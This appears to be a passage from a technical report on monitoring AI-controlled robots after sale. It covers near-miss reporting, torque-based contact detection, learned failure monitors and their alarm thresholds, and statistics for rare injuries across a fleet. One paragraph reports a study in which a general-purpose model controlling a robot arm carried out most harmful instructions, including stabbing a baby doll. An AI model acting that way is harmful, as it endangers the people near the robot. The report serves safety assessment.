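- **Single event:** the detector misses a person inside the stopping distance, or the robot injures someone.
- **Several events:** three workers at one warehouse report near misses within a month.
- **Gradual shift:** the detector finds people a little later each month after a warehouse changes its lighting.
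- **Outside tolerance:** the reaction time stays above 120 milliseconds after a technician has serviced the robot.

An investigation goes further than a review. The maker preserves the data, replays the recorded images through the detector, looks for the same fault at other sites and writes down what it finds. Outside information should also trigger an investigation, for example when the detector's supplier reports a weakness or an authority asks about a similar robot.

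Near misses need their own reporting form. The draft standard defines a complaint as a claim that a system breaks the rules or has caused harm. A worker who reports jumping out of a robot's way in time may be claiming neither, so a register limited to complaints could leave out some of the most useful reports.

### Getting data from the people who use the robot

Two rows of the plan depend on the employer or integrator, but the delegated acts need not include the AI Act's reporting duties for users. They also need not include the rule, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* page, that a user must suspend a system it has reason to think presents a risk.

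Under the draft standard, a provider that cannot monitor a system directly puts monitoring requirements in the instructions for use. A robot maker can do this too, since the Machinery Regulation already requires instructions. But the Regulation does not oblige the employer to send the maker any information. EU workplace law requires employers to keep a list of accidents that leave a worker unfit for work for more than three working days, but a bruised hand or a near miss usually falls below that threshold.

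The most direct way to fill the gap is a contract requiring the employer to report every injury and near miss within a day, announce changes of layout or uniform, and allow visits. The maker needs a contract anyway to use the robot's data under the Data Act. But an employer that fears a claim may prefer not to record a near miss, and few makers will sue a customer over missing reports. A large retailer can strike the clause before signing. If the maker sells through an integrator, its contract binds only the integrator, who has to pass the terms on, and they may lapse when somebody resells the robot. A market surveillance authority cannot enforce these terms.

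On-device summaries are less of a burden on the employer. Each robot records its stops, reaction times, mismatches between radar and detector, and software changes, and sends only the totals. A robot that produces 200 four-byte numbers an hour generates 3.2 MB in a working year of 4,000 hours. At an offline site, a technician can collect the file on a memory stick. Totals also reveal much less about individual workers than video does.

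Summaries contain only what their designers thought to count. If the maker later suspects that dark uniforms are the problem, it won't be able to confirm this from the totals, so the robot should also keep the clips used to compute them. If a technician collects the data quarterly, the robot must store about 210 GB of clips and numerical data between visits. The maker could then miss a dangerous fault for three months unless someone at the warehouse phones to report it.

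Site audits can uncover problems that neither the robot nor the employer reports. The maker's staff can talk to workers, compare the accident book with the robot's log, and walk into the stopping zone in the clothes people actually wear. If the book lists six contacts and the log shows only four, the log is incomplete. But an audit covers only one or two days, and people may be more careful while the auditors watch. Audits also provide little evidence about rare misses. Two audits a year at each of the 20 warehouses, with 200 test entries per audit, would give 8,000 entries a year. The earlier estimate for performance level d allowed fewer than one miss in 10 million entries, and auditors would need 1,250 years to make that many.

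The maker therefore needs all three, starting with the contract, because the other two depend on the access it grants. The maker can use the summaries to decide where to send auditors. A warehouse that reports no near misses in six months, while its robots stop for people as often as robots elsewhere, deserves an early visit because its staff have probably stopped filling in the forms. If a customer refuses reports, data collection and visits, the maker can still offer it version A, whose certified scanner depends much less on what the maker can learn after the sale.

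## Detecting failures and contacts while the robot runs

A monitoring plan can set alarm levels only for events that the robot records. Some of these events, such as a stop that a scanner triggers, can be detected without a learned model. Others come from runtime monitors, which score the robot's behaviour as it works and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Most monitors that researchers have built for learned controllers predict whether the robot will finish its task, not whether it will hurt somebody.

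### Stops and breached distances

A safety controller can log the time and cause of every protective stop. In version A of the example fleet, this log shows the maker when something entered the scanner's zones. But each stop is a case in which the protection worked, and the scanner responds the same way to a worker and a trolley. A busy aisle also produces more stops than a quiet one, even if the robot is equally safe in both.

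The distance between person and robot is more informative. The minimum separation distance under ISO 10218 shrinks as the arm slows down, so software can recalculate it many times a second and compare it with the measured distance to the nearest person. If the person is closer than the minimum while the arm is still moving, the robot records a near miss without a worker having to report it. In the earlier example, the minimum was 1.19 metres, so a log entry with a person 0.9 metres from an arm moving at 1 metre a second deserves an investigation even if the arm touched nobody.

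This comparison needs a sensor that measures distance, so a scanner that outputs only "zone occupied" is not enough. In version B, the distance may come from the learned detector, so the maker still needs the independent radar to record breaches by people the detector misses.

### Contact inferred from joint torques

When something pushes against an arm, the push changes the torque at its joints. Software can therefore infer a contact from signals inside the robot, without a touch-sensitive skin. Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer (2017), in *Robot Collisions*, survey these methods, which commercial arms such as the KUKA iiwa and ABB's YuMi use. They start from the arm's equation of motion:

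M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + g(q) = τ_m − τ_F + τ_ext

- q, q̇ and q̈ are the joints' angles, speeds and accelerations.
- M is the arm's inertia, Cq̇ covers centrifugal and similar effects, and g is gravity.
- τ_m is the motor torque, τ_F is friction, and τ_ext is the torque from an outside contact.

In principle, the software could calculate every other term and treat the remainder as contact. But it would have to derive the accelerations from measured angles, which amplifies noise and adds delay. The usual solution is to track the arm's momentum, p = M(q)q̇, which requires only speeds, and to compute a residual r:

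r(t) = K [p(t) − p(0) − ∫₀ᵗ (τ_m − τ_F + Cᵀq̇ − g + r) ds]

Apart from the correction term r, the integral is the momentum the arm would have gained without any contact. The residual stays near zero while nothing touches the arm, and moves towards τ_ext when something does. The software reports a contact when the residual crosses a threshold. The method works the same way whether a script or a neural network produced the motion, so it suits learned controllers well.

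Suppose a force of 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water, acts on the arm 0.5 metres from a joint, producing a torque of 5 newton-metres (Nm). With a threshold of 4 Nm and a gain K of 25 per second, the residual crosses the threshold after 64 milliseconds, during which an arm moving at 1 metre a second travels about 6 centimetres. A gain of 100 would cut the delay to 16 milliseconds. However, a high gain amplifies noise and can cause false alarms, while a low gain causes delays and missed contacts, as *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025) explains.

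The residual can also help an investigator work out which part of the arm somebody touched, because a push on the third link affects the first three joints but none further out. The exact point is harder to find. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) gives the example of a two-joint arm moving in a plane, where a contact has three unknowns (two force components and a position) but the joints supply only two measurements. An extra force sensor at the base supplies the missing measurements.

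### What the torque method misses

The smallest force the method can detect depends on where the force acts. With the 4 Nm threshold, a force of 8 newtons is enough at 0.5 metres from the joint, but 40 newtons are needed at 0.1 metres. A force that points straight at a joint's axis produces no torque at that joint.

Unknown loads make this worse for a picking robot. If the software's estimate of an item's mass is wrong by 0.5 kilograms and the arm holds the item 0.8 metres from the joint, the resulting torque error is 3.9 Nm. The maker must either raise the threshold or have the robot weigh each item after lifting it. An arm that works while its base is driving has a similar problem, because the base's acceleration also loads the joints.

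Cheap arms usually have no torque sensors, so their software estimates torque from motor current. In *CoPRE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well such arms detect light contact. Their method trains a network on motion without contact to predict the normal torque, then compares the prediction with the measured torque to detect contact. The network doesn't receive the most recent measurements, because they would make its prediction start to reflect the contact and so shrink the difference.

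Two arms each completed 45 trials of pushing stacks of books that took between 1.5 and 5.5 newtons to slide. The method detected 74.1% of the contacts on the first arm and 82.2% on the second. The two comparison methods detected none on the first arm, and 16.3% and 42.2% on the second. The method's detection rate reached 90% at 3.5 newtons on the first arm and 5.5 newtons on the second.

The 82.2% counts every detection within half a second, which would be fast enough for a log but often too slow to prevent an injury. Within a tenth of a second, the rate was only 20.7%. When Zhu and colleagues relaxed the alarm limit on the first arm, detection rose from 74.1% to 95.6%, but false alarms on new motions also rose, from 3.3% to 12.4% of contact-free time. They tested only contact through the gripper or an object in it, not contact with other parts of the arm, such as an elbow brushing a worker's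 shoulder.

The torque does not distinguish a blunt contact from a sharp one, or a hand from a carton, and a picking robot touches cartons all day. Haddadin and colleagues treat telling accidental from intended contact as a separate step that depends on the task. They also warn that simply stopping after a collision can leave the robot blocking or holding the person. The log should therefore record how long the force lasted after the stop.

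Other harms barely change the joint torques. If the gripper drops a 200-gram jar at a reach of 0.8 metres, the torque changes by 1.6 Nm, well below the 4 Nm threshold. Dropping a heavy box causes a clear change, but the arm's torques do not show whether the box landed on a foot. Nor do they show whether the mobile base has run into an ankle or knocked over a shelf. The punctured aerosol can in New Jersey involved no collision with a person.

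### SAFE: reading the controller's internal features

Learned monitors can use far more information than joint torques. *SAFE* tests a failure detector on three VLAs. The detector relies on a VLA's internal features (the numbers its last layer computes before producing an action), which often differ between successful and failed runs. In one simulated benchmark, the features from failed runs of different tasks clustered in the same region.

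The monitor is a small network of one or two layers that reads these features at each time step t and outputs a failure score s_t. In one version, the network gives each step a value between 0 and 1 and adds up the values so far:

s_t = Σ σ(g(e_τ)), for τ = 1 to t

Here e_τ is the feature vector at step τ, g is the small network, and σ maps g's output to a value between 0 and 1. Another version uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps. Training requires both successful and failed runs, each with one outcome label.

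Failure scores are usually evaluated by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. As a percentage, it is 100 for a perfect monitor and 50 for random guessing. *SAFE* averaged 78 across four simulated settings on tasks absent from its training. On a real arm, tested on 13 tasks with 60 runs each, no monitor exceeded 64 on unseen tasks. A maker should give more weight to the real-arm result because a warehouse robot regularly has to handle new items.

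Training on one label per run also makes it harder to tell when a failure began. If a robot grasps a carrot correctly and drops it ten seconds later, every moment of the run is labelled a failure, including the good grasp. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) shows examples in which SAFE's alarm comes too early or too late. The timing matters for the robot's log because a clip that starts 20 seconds before the alarm misses the cause if the alarm is 30 seconds late.

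Ma and colleagues address this by having people label the start of the failure in the runs where the detector is least certain. Park, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid this labelling in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*. They train the detector so that its highest score in a failed run exceeds its highest score in a successful one, and its scores within a failed run rise after the likely start of the failure. The detector's alarms came close to the starting points people had marked.

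### Setting the alarm threshold

A score becomes an alarm only when it crosses a threshold. SAFE and several other monitors set theirs by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past runs to limit the rate of errors on new ones. It has four steps:

1. Collect successful runs that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Calculate the average score at each time step, μ_t.
3. Find a band h_t above the average such that a chosen share of successful runs, 1 − α, stays below μ_t + h_t from start to finish.
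4. During operation, raise an alarm as soon as s_t exceeds δ_t = μ_t + h_t.

If the average score halfway through a pick is 0.20 and the band is 0.15, the alarm level at that moment is 0.35. The method guarantees that the probability of a new successful run setting off an alarm at any point during the run is at most α. With α at 5%, a robot that attempts 30 runs an hour could still average up to 1.5 false alarms an hour.

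The conformal guarantee limits false alarms but does not cover failed runs. A monitor that always outputs zero satisfies it, because it never raises a false alarm, yet it misses every failure. A maker that tells an authority its monitor is "conformally calibrated at 95%" has therefore not claimed anything about how many failures the monitor catches.

The maker could get a similar guarantee for missed failures, but would have to calibrate on failed runs. With n such runs, the method cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1/(n + 1). Guaranteeing that it misses at most 10% of harmful events would therefore require at least nine recorded ones. If the example fleet injured one person a year, collecting nine would take nine years, during which version C would use 108 different policies. Staged contacts with a dummy would provide data sooner, but the guarantee would cover only contacts like the staged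 ones.

Even the limit on false alarms assumes exchangeability, which roughly means that new runs come from the same mix of conditions as the calibration runs. When *SAFE* calibrated on familiar tasks and tested on unfamiliar ones, the false alarm rate exceeded the chosen level on three of five benchmarks. In version C, each monthly update changes the internal features that SAFE reads, so the maker would have to recalibrate the monitor after every update and probably retrain it too.

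### FIPER: novelty and indecision

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor that combines two scores and needs no failed runs for training.

One of FIPER's scores measures how unfamiliar a scene is. FIPER trains a network to reproduce the outputs of another network, which has fixed random weights, on images from successful runs. The trained network is less accurate on unfamiliar scenes, so the size of its error serves as the score.

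The other score measures the policy's uncertainty about its actions. Many learned policies generate actions partly at random, so FIPER samples a batch of possible action chunks from the policy and calculates their entropy, a measure of how widely they scatter. Variance would be misleading because it can be high even when the actions would all work. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, for example, the policy produces two very different but tightly grouped sets of actions, and either will work. Entropy stays low in that case and rises when the actions scatter without a clear pattern.

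FIPER adds up each of its two scores over a short window and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds. A new scene that the policy handles confidently therefore causes no alarm. Across three simulated and two real tasks, FIPER caught 91% of failures, on average about 30% of the way through the maximum length of a run. It also raised false alarms on 35% of successful runs.

Those results use a simpler threshold that the conformal guarantee does not cover. With the mean-plus-band threshold, false alarms fell to 16%, but FIPER caught only 72% of failures. If failures could endanger people, Römer and colleagues suggest raising an alarm when either score is high. With the same threshold, that rule caught 98% of failures but raised false alarms on 82% of successful runs. Few warehouses would tolerate a robot that stopped so often, though a maker could still use the alarms to decide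 which video clips to save.

### ReAP: judging an action before the robot takes it

A scene can look normal just before a mistake, such as when a gripper is about to release a box over the edge of a shelf. *REAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for such cases. A detector estimates the risk of failure from the current camera images. A separate predictor uses the policy's proposed actions to estimate how the detector's representation of the scene would change, then scores the predicted result. The monitor raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold.

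The predictor depends on the proposed actions. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with actions from another run of the same task, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.67. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without a false alarm, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

Liu and colleagues compared monitors on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks, with two VLAs, OpenVLA and π0. The table gives alarm time as a fraction of the run and counts a missed failure as 1. The last two columns are calculated from the averages that Liu and colleagues report and are not themselves published figures.

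| VLA | Monitor | Balanced accuracy | Mean alarm time | Failures caught | False alarms on successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | SAFE | 0.69 | 0.64 | 49% | 12% |
| OpenVLA | FIPER | 0.81 | 0.81 | 69% | 7% |
| OpenVLA | ReAP | 0.77 | 0.33 | 81% | 27% |
| π0 | SAFE | 0.87 | 0.38 | 84% | 11% |
| π0 | FIPER | 0.87 | 0.52 | 85% | 12% |
| π0 | ReAP | 0.865 | 0.40 | 78% | 5% |

On OpenVLA, ReAP raised alarms much earlier than the others, but it also raised false alarms on more than a quarter of successful runs. This may be partly because it raises an alarm when either of two thresholds is crossed. If each threshold allows a false alarm rate of 15%, the two together can allow up to 30%. On π0, ReAP had the fewest false alarms but missed the most failures. A maker that compared only balanced accuracy would overlook these differences.

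On a real robot, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.80 for picking cubes and 0.90 for stacking plates. These tests recorded the alarms without stopping the robot, so they do not show how much damage an earlier stop would have prevented.

### When conditions change

A failure monitor is most useful when the robot meets something new, but new conditions also make its score less reliable. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) tested five monitors in 6,000 simulated runs with changed positions, backgrounds or objects. In one set of tasks with moved objects, ROC-AUC ranged from 78 to 96. In another, three of the five monitors scored below 50, which is worse than chance. Lee and Har's own monitor scored highest in both sets, with 96 and 64. At each step, it must run five variants of the model with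 slightly altered weights and measure how much their actions disagree.

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested failure detection on a real arm with new objects and tasks, clutter, different lighting and altered starting positions. It measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. SAFE scored 0.41 on π0, while a rule that predicted failure every time would have scored 0.73.

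That comparison makes SAFE look worse than it is. The score of 0.73 for always predicting failure implies that about 58% of the test runs failed, and that rule scores well when most runs fail. In a warehouse where one run in a thousand fails, it would score about 0.002. SAFE's figure is also an average over nine alarm settings, some of which a maker would never choose. Even so, SAFE missed many failures in tests where failures were common.

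Rajaprakash and colleagues then added runs with distracting objects, changed backgrounds and reworded instructions to the monitor's training and calibration data, which raised F1 to 0.54. Adding them only to the training data gave a slightly higher F1 of 0.58. With another VLA, π0-FAST, the full method reached 0.81, compared with 0.75 for SAFE and 0.77 for always predicting failure. A maker could do much the same before sale by varying the lighting, goods and layout in its own tests. This doesn't restore the conformal guarantee for conditions the maker didn't anticipate.

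SAFECAST also reports a ROC-AUC of 0.26 for SAFE on π0, much lower than the numbers in *SAFE*, but the two papers calculate the measure differently. *SAFE* considers every possible threshold, while Rajaprakash and colleagues take the area under a curve that covers only their nine alarm settings. Always predicting failure scores 0 on their scale but would score 0.5 under the standard calculation. The 0.26 therefore does not mean that SAFE did worse than chance, and it is not comparable with the 78.

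### Delay and computing cost

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, points out that a collision may happen while the monitor meant to prevent it is still diagnosing the problem. The survey describes a monitor that responds in under 100 milliseconds, but an arm moving at 1 metre a second covers up to 10 centimetres in that time.

Liu and colleagues measured how long several monitors take with a VLA called π0.5, which needs 67 milliseconds to produce an action chunk by itself:

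| Monitor | Time per check, in milliseconds | Includes running the VLA? |
|---|---|---|
| ReAP, detector only | 10 | No |
| SAFE | 67 | Yes |
| ReAP, predictor | 81 | Yes |
| FIPER | 225 | Yes |

SAFE adds almost no computing time because it reuses numbers the VLA has already computed. FIPER is slow because it needs a batch of possible actions. Asking a large vision-language model to judge the video is slower still. Park and colleagues report that their detector ran over 2,000 times faster than one such monitor and was more accurate.

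These times come from an NVIDIA A800 with 80 GB of memory, a data-centre processor. A mobile robot has to run its monitor on a smaller, battery-powered computer or send images over a network that may fail. If the robot's computer were four times slower, FIPER would need 0.9 seconds, more than twice the 0.4 seconds that one chunk of motion lasts in Sereact's controller. SAFE's small network would still finish well within 0.4 seconds. A maker should measure the delay on the robot itself while all its other programs are running.

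Computing time is only part of the delay. If ReAP's mean alarm time of 0.33 of the run held for the example fleet's two-minute runs, alarms would come about 40 seconds in on average. That may be early enough to save a badly packed box, but a person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers the last metre to the arm in about 0.6 seconds, so protection against collisions still has to come from the scanner or person detector.

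### Task failure and harm

Product safety law is concerned with harmful events, but the monitors above learn from labels for task failures:

| | Nobody hurt | Somebody hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | An ordinary pick | The arm bruises a hand and delivers the box |
| Task failed | A box falls in an empty aisle | A box falls on a worker's foot |

A monitor that learns to distinguish task failure from success may not help distinguish dangerous runs from safe ones. Ma and colleagues, for example, label a moment as failure when the robot "no longer makes meaningful progress toward the task objective". One of the real-arm tasks in *SAFE* is to pick up a knife and put it on a plate. A run in which the blade passed close to somebody's fingers would count as a success if the knife ended up on the plate.

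The mismatch is most obvious when the task itself is dangerous. *HazardArena* (2026) gives robots unsafe instructions, using a mannequin in place of a baby and a power strip disconnected from the mains. A trial counts as a success if the robot carries out the instruction, so an ideal task-failure monitor would raise no alert in a successful trial.

Task-failure monitors still have some safety value. SAFE raised an alarm when an object slipped out of the gripper, which the torque method can miss. But a low alarm rate is not evidence that the robot is safe, and a maker should not present it as such in its monitoring records.

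Some work in 2026 addresses harm directly, though much of it concerns dangerous instructions and scenes. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) tests whether policies hold still when acting would endanger a person's hand or body, or create a risk of fire, electric shock, water damage or a fall. Under its strictest criterion, ten model families acted in every case. That criterion counts even a tiny movement as unsafe, so the result doesn't measure how often the policies would injure somebody.

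*Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) examines a general-purpose model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as the controller of a robot arm. It cites an earlier hardware test in which the model refused 2 of 100 harmful instructions and carried out 60, including 17 of 20 attempts to stab a baby doll. In the paper's own 15 trials, which covered three household tasks, the model never refused and completed the harm four times. The existing safety checks only limited the arm's speed and range, and a slow stab stays within both limits.

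The paper proposes calling the same model again to check for harm while the robot works. This takes few extra resources because it needs no additional model, but a hazard the model missed when acting may also go undetected in the check. The check matters most for version D, since people at home can ask for almost anything. A warehouse robot receives harmless instructions such as "pick item 4711", and the danger comes from how it moves and what it holds.

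Written rules may suit the warehouse better. *LabGuard* (2026) turns a laboratory's safety rules into monitors that watch a learned controller in simulation. The monitors intervened in at most 0.5% of cases and did not reduce task success. But in most of these tests, the safety software itself recorded the violations, so a hazard outside its rules would not be counted.

A maker could write similar rules based on its risk assessment. One rule could save a clip and alert an engineer whenever the radar detects a person within half a metre and the joint torques indicate a contact the task does not require. Another could limit the grip force for every item listed as pressurised in the warehouse's stock list, which might have prevented the accident with the bear repellent. Unlike a failure score, each rule addresses a specific way the robot could hurt someone.

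The maker can test the detectors by staging the events, as HazardArena does with its mannequin. An instrumented dummy hand could touch the gripper, elbow and base while the robot carries light and heavy items, and the maker could count how many of these contacts appear in the log.

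## Estimating rare harms and drift across a fleet

Staged contacts show whether a robot records a given kind of event. To learn how often such events happen in real warehouses, the maker must count them across the fleet and estimate how much chance could have affected the count. With the example fleet, the maker can answer some questions within hours, but others would take decades.

### What a year without an injury proves

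Suppose the 200 robots work for a year, or 800,000 robot-hours, and nobody gets hurt. The true injury rate could still be above zero, because a fleet with a low rate can easily go a year without an injury. The useful figure is the highest rate at which an injury-free year would still be plausible.

If injuries happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

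e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / T ≈ 3 / T

Under this "rule of three", 800,000 hours without an injury gives the example fleet an upper bound of 3 / 800,000, or 3.75 injuries per million hours. Showing that the rate is below one per million hours takes 3 million hours without an injury, or 3.75 years. If one person is injured in that time, the bound becomes 4.74 / T, where T is the hours of operation, and the maker needs almost six years in total to show the same thing.

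One in a million per hour is also the ceiling for dangerous failures at performance level d. To prove that a learned person detector meets this level by counting failures alone, a maker would need about 3.75 years without a dangerous failure. Cars have the same problem on a larger scale. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) concluded that autonomous vehicles would have to drive millions of miles, and possibly billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of injuries and deaths.

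Drug regulators use the rule of three for side effects that nobody had in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes the paradox that the rule can assign an unobserved side effect a higher frequency than it really has. After 100 hours of operation without an injury, a robot's upper bound is 3 injuries per 100 hours. This bound correctly reflects how little one can conclude from 100 hours, but it would be absurd as an estimate of the injury rate.

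The assumption of independence is doubtful for robots that run the same weights and work ten to a warehouse. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a robot that succeeds in 20 out of 20 trials could still have a true success rate as low as 83.2%. By the same calculation, if 20 warehouses went a year without an injury, about one similar warehouse in six could still be dangerous, even if a year were long enough to expose every dangerous site. Adding robots at the same 20 sites would not improve this figure.

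### Injuries missing from the count

The rule also assumes that the maker hears about every injury. If it hears about only half of them, a year without reports gives an upper bound of 7.5 per million hours instead of 3.75.

Public statistics are of little help in estimating rare harms from robots. Researchers at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health found 41 robot-related deaths at American workplaces between 1992 and 2017, but they had to search death records by keyword and could have missed any that called the robot a "machine". Minor injuries are even harder to count, because many go unreported or fall below the thresholds for official records. Injury records also rarely include the robots' operating hours, which are needed to calculate a rate.

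Dividing the number of complaints by the fleet's operating hours does not give the injury rate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance in medicine similarly advises companies not to estimate how common a side effect is from voluntary reports by doctors and patients.

A maker with two separate records can estimate how many events are missing from both. Suppose the employers' accident books list 12 painful contacts and the robots' logs show 20, with 8 contacts in both. The robots recorded 8 of the 12 contacts in the books, or two thirds. If they recorded two thirds of all contacts, the total is 20 ÷ ⅔ = 30. The two records together list 24 different contacts, so about six are in neither. The true total is probably higher, because hard blows are more likely than light ones to appear in both records, which makes the records look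 more complete than they are.

### When a new policy restarts the count

In version C, the maker replaces the policy every month, so each policy runs for only about 67,000 hours. If the maker counts each policy's hours separately, a month without an injury gives an upper bound of 45 injuries per million hours, twelve times the bound for a full year. No policy would come close to the 3 million hours needed to show a rate below one per million hours.

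Some fleets may change even faster. AgiBot's *Learning while Deploying* describes a method for retraining a policy on a robot fleet's own runs and human corrections, then sending the updated policy back to the robots. Researchers already find changing systems hard to assess. In *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025), the robot navigated by itself for more than 90% of the mission time, but the team found it difficult to claim specific achievements because the system and the test conditions kept changing.

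Pooling the months would restore the stronger bound only if the new policy is no more dangerous than the old one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much old evidence is worth when an assessor is fairly sure, but not certain, that this condition holds. In their example, an unchanged autonomous vehicle has driven through the winter and will now be used in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that it is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter, and wants to show that it fails in at most one scenario in 1,000. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident of this. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises the figure to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more failure-free summer scenarios would.

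At that exchange rate, a month of experience with an old policy would be worth less than four days with the new one. The figure depends on the example's assumptions, and the value of old evidence levels off as it accumulates. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, so their work doesn't justify applying the figure directly to a retrained robot.

The maker has a better case for pooling data across policy versions if it analyses the robot's parts separately. The scanner and brakes stay the same when the policy changes, so evidence about their failures carries over unless the new policy makes them work under different conditions. For the policy itself, the maker could randomly assign the old and new versions to robots within each warehouse and compare how close the arms come to people. It should decide before the trial what difference would rule out pooling.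 Whether the law treats the new version as a new product is a separate question.

### Comparing policies

A maker can use a fleet to compare the task performance of two policies very quickly. *Physical AI* estimates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy, which is a lot for a laboratory. Telling 97% from 98% takes about 3,800 runs per policy, but the example fleet completes 6,000 runs an hour. Injuries take far longer to compare. If one policy injured one person a year and another injured two, each would have to run on the whole fleet for more than 20 years before the maker could reliably tell them apart. A maker can therefore know within hours that a new policy picks better, without having any direct evidence on whether it injures more people.

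Published comparisons often rest on far fewer trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recommends about 100 real trials for each reported success rate, which gives a margin of error of up to ten percentage points. It also criticises large evaluations that report no confidence intervals. In *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*, the Siemens team required at least 70% success before starting the next round of data collection. A robot that packs 21 of 30 bags meets that requirement, but its true success rate could be from about 51% to 85%.

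Sequential tests, which check the results after each trial and stop once the answer is clear, can save some of this work. *Physical AI* describes one that needs up to 32% fewer trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to measures more detailed than success or failure. A maker could use this extension to compare the smallest distance each policy keeps from people, since every encounter yields a measurement even if nobody is hurt.

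Simulation can also reduce the number of real trials needed. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real trials with many simulated ones. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, one method of this kind saves up to a quarter of the real trials when simulated and real results agree closely, and none when they are unrelated. To estimate injuries this way, a maker would first need enough real injuries or near misses to check the simulator against.

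### What deployed robots have achieved

The most detailed field data come from an Amazon robot that packs items into fabric storage bins. In *Stow* (2025), people checked the outcome of 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse:

| Outcome | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Item stored correctly | 85,859 | 85.9% |
| Item not stored, but still held safely | 9,311 | 9.3% |
| An item fell to the floor | 3,767 | 3.8% |
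| Other defect, such as an item sticking out of the bin | 819 | 0.8% |
| Item damaged | 244 | 0.24% |

The robot uses learned models to see, but engineers designed its movements, so it's only a partial guide to VLAs. Even so, it shows that a maker can measure damage to goods precisely, since 244 cases give a margin of error of only about 0.03 percentage points. If the example fleet damaged goods at the same rate, it would damage about 59,000 items a year. The robot's software labelled dropped items and failed attempts, but the damage figures depended on people inspecting the goods.

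Companies that use VLAs publish less. Nomagic gave the relative drop in how often its robots needed help but not the rate itself, although Kahn reports that they complete two million picks a month for one customer alone. Nomagic's chief scientist said that automation often stops paying if a person has to step in even once an hour. For the example fleet, that would mean stepping in on one run in 30.

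Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the company's humanoid robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in over 1,250 hours. The targets were more than 99% correct placement per shift and no human interventions, but Figure does not give the rates it achieved. Even if nobody was hurt in those hours, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 2.4 injuries per thousand hours. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's robots completed 56% of household trials in 30 homes they had not seen, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's data on human behaviour.

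Some high success rates include human help. In *Mulligan* (2026), robots completed 98% of 1,009 task attempts while they were still learning, but an operator watched every attempt and could take over. The figure measures the robot and operator together, so it is of little use to a warehouse in predicting what the robot would do alone.

Falling intervention rates also need careful interpretation. The system in *ARMADA* (2025) cut the rate of human intervention by 23.3 percentage points after two rounds of retraining, compared with 8.8 points for an older method. This is good evidence that the robots needed less help with their tasks. But *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), on autonomous vehicles, warns against extrapolating from a trend in human takeovers to a claim about safety. People might intervene less because the robot has improved, or because they have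 stopped watching closely.

### Why most alarms are false

A runtime monitor gives the maker many more events to study than injuries do. Suppose that 98% of the fleet's 24 million yearly runs succeed, and that the monitor catches 80% of failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of successful runs:

- 480,000 failed runs × 80% = 384,000 true alarms
- 23.52 million successful runs × 5% = 1.18 million false alarms

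Each robot raises about 1.5 false alarms an hour, and only a quarter of all alarms are real task failures. These assumptions are not pessimistic. They are close to the best false alarm rate in the tests by Liu and colleagues, in which ReAP caught 78% of failures with 5% false alarms. In those tests only 80.4% of runs succeeded, so most alarms were true. The same monitor looks much worse on a more reliable robot:

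| Successful runs | True alarms a year | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.84 million | 0.96 million | 80% |
| 98% | 384,000 | 1.18 million | 25% |
| 99.9% | 19,200 | 1.20 million | 1.6% |

Very few of these alarms concern harm. If the fleet injures one person a year, at most one of the year's 1.56 million alarms comes from the run that caused the injury, and that run may raise no alarm if the robot completed its task. Spending one minute on each alarm would take 26,000 hours a year, the work of more than a dozen people.

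The simplest remedy is to raise the threshold. If that cut false alarms to 1% of successful runs and the detection rate to 50%, the total would fall to about 475,000 alarms, half of them true. But the monitor would miss 240,000 failures a year instead of 96,000.

A severity filter keeps only the alarms that could matter for safety, such as those with a person within a metre, an unexpected contact or an item marked as hazardous. If 2% of alarms pass, one person can review the remaining 31,000 at three minutes each. The filter would miss a pressurised can that the stock list does not mark as hazardous. It would also miss delayed harm, such as when the robot leaves an item hanging over the edge of a shelf and it falls on somebody an hour later. The filter covers only runs that raised an alarm, so it can't find a bruised hand in a successful pick. The maker should therefore search every run for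 contacts near people, whatever the failure monitor's score.

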